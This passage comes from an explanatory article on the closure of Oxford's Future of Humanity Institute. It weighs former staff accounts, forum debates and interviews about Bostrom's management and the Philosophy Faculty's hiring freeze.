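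The comparison is weaker for human enhancement, the part of Bostrom's work closest to Torres's charge. FHI's closing statement lists the ethics of enhancement among the institute's subjects, whereas the Global Priorities Institute had no research programme on it. A philosopher who found longtermism harmless might still have objected to papers on selecting embryos for intelligence. But that philosopher would also have had to object to another centre in the same Faculty, run for many years by Savulescu, who once argued that "moral bioenhancement" should be compulsory.

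## What do former staff say about how FHI was managed?

Former FHI staff argue about administration, and about whether the Faculty or Bostrom did more to ruin the institute's relationship with the Faculty. They rarely blame FHI's ideas for the closure. Much of this argument was in the comments on Sandberg's Final Report on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's four years with the Faculty

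Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf from 2011 to 2015. When forum users asked why Oxford had been so uncooperative, he said he expected "garden variety incompetence on Bostrom's part" in managing the relationship to be a big part of the explanation. He predicted that it was the largest single cause of the closure. He wrote that the breakdown "was not one-sided" and that FHI's version was misleading because it was incomplete.

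Ó hÉigeartaigh's best evidence is his experience with the Faculty's head of administration, whom he remembers as Tom. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, his colleagues saw Tom as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything FHI wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know Tom and began meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been skipping or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping these steps had caused Tom a great deal of extra work. After that, Tom regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

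Ó hÉigeartaigh's account reflects well on him, so it calls for some caution. But he describes a case in which most of the trouble went away while the Faculty's rules stayed the same, which suggests that the rules were not the whole problem.

Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Bostrom for the lack of such cooperation at other times. He says Bostrom was pedantic and stubborn about a huge range of things, "from expensive cups to fonts", and refused to follow procedures that would not have hindered the research. In his account, FHI treated many small disagreements with the university as battles to win, which took up its own staff's time as well as the Faculty's and used up goodwill it needed for more important matters. He thinks Bostrom was right to defend FHI's intellectual independence even when this had drawbacks, but wrong to be equally unyielding about things that had nothing to do with it. He argues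 that an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to work with in other respects.

Ó hÉigeartaigh left about five years before the freeze, so his claim about the closure is a prediction from what he saw earlier. However, he says he was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022. He also acknowledges that his feelings may colour his judgement. He went on to help run similar centres at Cambridge without the freedom Bostrom had, and it frustrated him to see Bostrom waste it.

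His explanation, like those based on FHI's ideas, must also account for why the Faculty waited until 2020 to stop FHI hiring if the two were already quarrelling in 2011. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the damage compounded over time. FHI's growth probably made it worse, and FHI had also lost Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been keeping the peace.

### Flynn and the long hours

Carrick Flynn, another former member of staff, blames Oxford instead: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He describes the end as a years-long struggle with terrible casualties. He also says he was the person behind the 308 emails, and confirms the figure. He says he was there when Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day, and that those hours are not exaggerated. Singh joined in 2017, so Flynn saw a later period than Ó hÉigeartaigh did.

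Flynn's testimony settles whether the work was as extreme as Sandberg and Bostrom reported, but not who caused it. He does not say what the 308 emails were about, or whether somebody on good terms with the Faculty could have managed with fewer. "Oxford killed it" is true in the sense that the university closed FHI, but Flynn doesn't say why Oxford would want to close it.

He had misgivings about the praise that FHI's operations (administrative) staff received after the closure. Their sacrifices later had terrible consequences for their health, family lives and sometimes careers, and he wanted to discourage others from doing the same. He was still grateful to them, because he believed they had kept FHI running long enough for its work to spread to other organisations.

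Ó hÉigeartaigh strongly agreed about the long hours. He said FHI had a habit of praising people, especially in administration and management, for working "stupidly hard/long" when it should have fixed what made those hours necessary. This bothered him so much that it contributed to his leaving. He conceded that the problem may have become impossible to fix once both sides were angry, but he was sure FHI could have fixed it while he worked there.

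The two men's accounts support each other on this point. If an institute can function only when somebody works 21 hours a day, its director has a management problem, even if an unreasonable Faculty created the work. Flynn also credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to keep FHI alive by handling the Faculty carefully, and says they differ only in how they divide the blame. He compares his own time in that role to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other. The bigger one was presumably Oxford, and the other must have been FHI.

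### Was it fair to blame Bostrom?

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objected angrily to Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment. He argued that universities put enormous pressure on unusual institutes, that Bostrom had resisted it longer than anyone else, and that this resistance led to friction. He added that he did not much trust Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement, because he thought the Cambridge centres had given in to the same pressure. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka was confusing intellectual independence with administrative procedure, and was attacking his whole career in response to a criticism of Bostrom's bureaucratic mistakes.

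Linch, a forum user, thought that "garden variety incompetence" may have been a poor choice of words but that Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment was otherwise fair. It answered a question people were asking, it concerned Bostrom's work as director, and other former staff could confirm or dispute it. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he had not chosen the phrase carefully. The person he was answering had listed it among several possible explanations, most of which blamed Oxford, and he had applied it to Bostrom. He would have worded it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim. He added that Oxford had behaved very badly at points, though not much worse than he would expect from an institution so old and large, and that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from its reputation.

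Linch nevertheless argued that FHI would have brought Oxford more prestige than it got from Oxford. Another user answered that an ordinary philosophy faculty would find FHI's list of papers short for nearly twenty years of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that Oxford philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he is right, the Faculty was putting up with a difficult institute whose achievements it did not value much. Even Linch accepted that FHI was quite possibly "unusually difficult/annoying to work with".

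Habryka softened his position after talking privately to other people who had been at FHI. He still thought Oxford had done unreasonable things, but he now believed that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had hurt both sides. He doesn't name the people he spoke to, but his concession is stronger evidence than agreement from another critic because he had started out defending Bostrom.

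### The call for Bostrom to resign

An anonymous author had made a similar case on the same forum in March 2023, more than a year before FHI closed. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* proposed that he remain an Oxford professor and a senior researcher at FHI but let somebody else run the institute. The post claims that he had gone through between five and ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them, and that he discouraged investment in the relationship with the university.

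According to the post, these habits helped to cause the freeze, and the Faculty was refusing to let FHI hire until it solved its administrative problems. This account is more specific than anything in the Final Report because it gives both a reason for the freeze and a condition for ending it. The post also links the freeze to the end of the Research Scholars Programme and the departure of most of the AI governance team.

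The author thought the apology had made a bad situation worse. FHI's only remaining full-time researcher on biological risks, Jonas Sandbrink, had recently resigned, complaining of the director's "careless attitude" to social justice and basic decency. FHI's website no longer listed anyone in research support. The author predicted the freeze would continue for as long as Bostrom stayed. He stayed, and the freeze was never lifted, but this does not prove that a new director would have ended it.

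Readers can't check who wrote *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* or how the author knew about FHI's internal affairs. The author never claims to have worked there. A note at the end says that the author wanted to avoid "interpersonal drama" and was not afraid for their career. One commenter pointed out that the post exaggerates when it says Bostrom's apology "reused" the racial slur, since he had quoted it while reproducing the old email. The commenter reasoned that if the author exaggerated something anyone could look up, the claims about FHI's internal affairs were probably exaggerated in places too.

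A former employee who had worked at FHI for two years replied that they broadly agreed and did not know anyone who thought Bostrom was a net benefit as a manager, but softened this remark after reading a more favourable comment by Ó hÉigeartaigh. They also complained that FHI had added no publications to its website in all of 2022. That example is unfair to Bostrom, since FHI lost the ability to update the site that year. But the site was also displaying news from six years earlier, which the Faculty's 2022 restrictions cannot explain.

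One commenter, a research scholar at FHI from 2018 to 2020, said they had never heard anyone there say that Bostrom should go, and did not think he should. But they also said it had been obvious to everyone that FHI had severe operational problems. Another commenter claimed that all the current and recent staff they knew wanted Bostrom to step down but were uncomfortable saying so. Both accounts could be true, since opinion may have turned against him after the freeze.

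Habryka replied that FHI's research depended on Bostrom and that closing the institute would be better than handing it to somebody who would make it ordinary. He conceded that Bostrom had overstretched himself by letting it grow so much. Someone else had favoured a change of director but now wanted Bostrom to stay for a while, so that he would not appear to be giving in to bullying over the email. The scandal may therefore have made it harder to replace him on other grounds.

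As a compromise, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that FHI appoint a second director with real power. He wrote that only Bostrom could have created FHI, and that the stubbornness behind its problems had also protected its researchers from the usual academic pressures. He said that during his time there, he could regularly talk Bostrom out of plans that would have annoyed the university for no good reason.

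### What Ough learned from interviews

The strongest written evidence about Bostrom's management is a letter from August 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built up the Research Scholars Programme, sent it to Bostrom when resigning. He also shared it with staff and some of FHI's allies, and later with Ough. In it, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to invest in communication with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter well before the email scandal and the closure, hoping that FHI would improve, so he was not looking for someone to blame for either.

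The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and had set FHI back administratively by about a year. If he is right about the damage, the Faculty must have taken complaints about his management seriously.

Ough's other interviews are consistent with the letter. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty. He came to the office in the afternoon and worked into the night, and Singh says she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who also thinks much of FHI's research was poor, told Ough (*The Anti-Catastrophe League*, 2025) that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" overrode signs that something was wrong. She said his stubbornness might suit a philosopher, but not the head of an institute in a deeply political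 environment.

The Faculty's complaints that Ough reports are minor. The university rebuked staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of this would justify a freeze, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of an institute that left work for other people to clear up. Nobody from the Faculty has given a public account, so any more serious complaints may be missing.

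Ough also found evidence for Sandberg's side. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project forecasting the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Treating the Faculty more politely might not have helped, because the university's procedures were too slow for a pandemic.

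Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Bostrom remembers new rules and procedures being introduced in 2019 or 2020 "to throw sand into the gears", and wishes he had closed FHI then. At a 2019 brainstorming session about what might destroy the institute, many staff suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and the suggestions included a hiring freeze. Ough nonetheless writes that the freeze in 2020 came as a shock to FHI.

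### What the Faculty wanted

Commenting on the Final Report, the philosopher Richard Chappell said he was shocked to learn that a philosophy department had stopped one of its own institutes from raising money, which seemed to him extremely unusual. He hoped to learn the reasons for this "extraordinary institutional hostility", and wondered whether Oxford had harmed its own finances for the sake of academic politics.

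An anonymous user estimated that FHI still had at least £10m in the bank in 2020, and argued that a ban on fundraising was therefore not fatal. The user proposed asking instead what problems at FHI could have driven the Faculty to such an unusual step, and why nobody could solve them in the next two or three years. This shifts the presumed fault from the Faculty, where Chappell's wording had placed it, to FHI. The point about money is correct but limited, because £10m was of little use to an institute that could not hire.

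Relations between FHI and Oxford kept getting worse after 2020. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which former staff say was poorly received. Cotton-Barratt's letter followed, and FHI lost Singh in June 2022. After the email became public, Oxford suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but Ough heard that the university refused to discuss it with them, saying it was a matter for the director. Until the investigation ended in August 2023, hardly anyone was left who could negotiate.

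The email may therefore have hurt FHI by using up most of its last year, even if it was not the reason for the non-renewal. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, it said no. Oxford has not disputed this, but it had just cleared him and could hardly have answered differently.

The cause of the freeze is unknown. Former staff describe years of friction, a new chair and an institute that had outgrown its Faculty, but none of them identifies the event or decision that made the Faculty act in 2020. The anonymous post says that FHI had to solve its administrative problems before it could hire again, but nobody on either side has said publicly what those problems were.
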